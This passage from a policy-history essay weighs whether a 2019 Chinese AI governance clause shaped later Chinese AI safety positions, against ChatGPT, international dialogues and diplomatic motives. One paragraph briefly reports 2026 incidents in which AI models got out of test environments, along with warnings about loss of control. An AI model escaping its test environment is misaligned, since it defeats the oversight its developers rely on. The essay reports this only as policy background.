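The release of ChatGPT is the most obvious alternative explanation. If the clause had changed the direction of Chinese policy, some effect should have appeared between 2019 and 2022. Instead, the committee dropped more advanced AI from its own norms, and the first binding rules dealt with online content. Sheehan finds that Chinese discussion of AI safety grew quickly in the first half of 2023, after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Ng, speaking of frontier AI safety in general, also said that discussion "really took off" after the launch. The concern existed before ChatGPT, since the paper by Huang and Gao was already a year old, but ChatGPT gave officials a reason to pay attention to it.

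International contacts explain much of China's later positions. In autumn 2023, Chinese and Western scientists began a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Britain invited China to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the summit, which gave Chinese experts a model for one of their own.

Chinese institutions sometimes name the sources they draw on, and these are recent and mostly foreign. In December 2024, 17 companies promised to advance research on frontier AI safety, among other things. Concordia AI reported that the think tank that followed up the pledge referred to the safety frameworks of the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Experts at a Beijing laboratory who interpreted TC260's first framework quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and one of the scientists' joint statements.

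Committee members took part in some of these contacts. Xue signed two of the first three statements from the dialogues, and Zeng worked with the UN. Foreign ideas therefore reached China partly through people who had already addressed future AI in the 2019 principles.

Foreign policy was a further motive. Sheehan points out that Chinese officials feared exclusion from international rule-making, so they had a reason to sign the Bletchley Declaration whether or not they shared its concerns. Beijing was also keener than Washington to publicise the two countries' planned talks on AI in 2026. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, Beijing announced the talks as a formal result of a summit, while the American side at first issued no statement.

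Diplomatic motives explain documents written for foreign readers better than they explain domestic ones. In February 2025 the government added AI safety to the risks that officials must monitor under its national emergency plan, alongside animal epidemics and financial disturbances. Few foreigners read such plans, so the change suggests some real concern, though not necessarily about AI escaping control.

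The 2026 incidents, in which models got out of test environments, can explain only the most recent warnings. In July Xue said misuse and loss of control had "already begun to emerge", and more people in the industry were asking whether to pause. The Qiushi essay in November gave a similar warning. But TC260 had published its first full scenario almost two years earlier.

### Direct influence, a common source or no connection

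The only solid evidence of direct influence is the ending that the Initiative's drafters reused. The clause may also have helped researchers in China, who can study a sensitive subject more easily if an official text recommends it. Before ChatGPT made the subject respectable, a sentence from a ministry's committee might have helped someone get a grant or a supervisor's permission. This is plausible, but no researcher is known to have said it happened.

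The involvement of the same people seems to explain the experts' own statements and the association better than the clause's influence does. Zeng was interested in superintelligence before the clause was written and long afterwards, and Xue was prominent in both 2019 and 2025. The connection is weaker nearer the top of the government, where these men were among many advisers and nobody has shown whose advice the leaders took.

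TC260's scenarios are most likely unconnected to the clause. They came from a different part of the government and contain ideas absent from the clause. A committee member could have advised the drafters, but there is no evidence of it.

The clause probably had little influence on later Chinese positions. If the Governance Committee had left it out of the eighth principle, the Initiative's line about AI's direction would probably have been slightly different. Zeng would still have had the Beijing AI Principles and his place at the UN, and TC260 would most likely have written the same scenario.
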